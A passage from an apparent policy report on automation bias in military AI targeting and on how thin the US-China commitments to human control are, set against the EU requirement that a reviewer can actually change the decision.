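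The results suggest that a short introduction to AI could make some staff trust it more than they should. Manson's account of an artillery targeter who went from scepticism to accepting everything is consistent with this. But Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed in knowledge, and did not test what happens when someone learns more. Their participants were also members of the public who faced no real consequences, so the experiment can't show how often a trained officer would approve a wrong target. Testing that would require realistic files with planted errors, and armed forces might well classify the results.

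Jack Shanahan, who led Project Maven in its early days, told Albergotti that there was a risk of relying too much on the machine and "short-circuiting critical human review".

Governments have so far agreed only on the general idea of human control. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, 2026). In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026).

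Neither statement sets a standard for review, such as what an officer must see, how long a check should take or who investigates afterwards. An officer who approved every nomination after 20 seconds would still be "involved" in Bessent's sense. EU data protection authorities, by contrast, require that a reviewer consider all the relevant data and have the power to change the decision.
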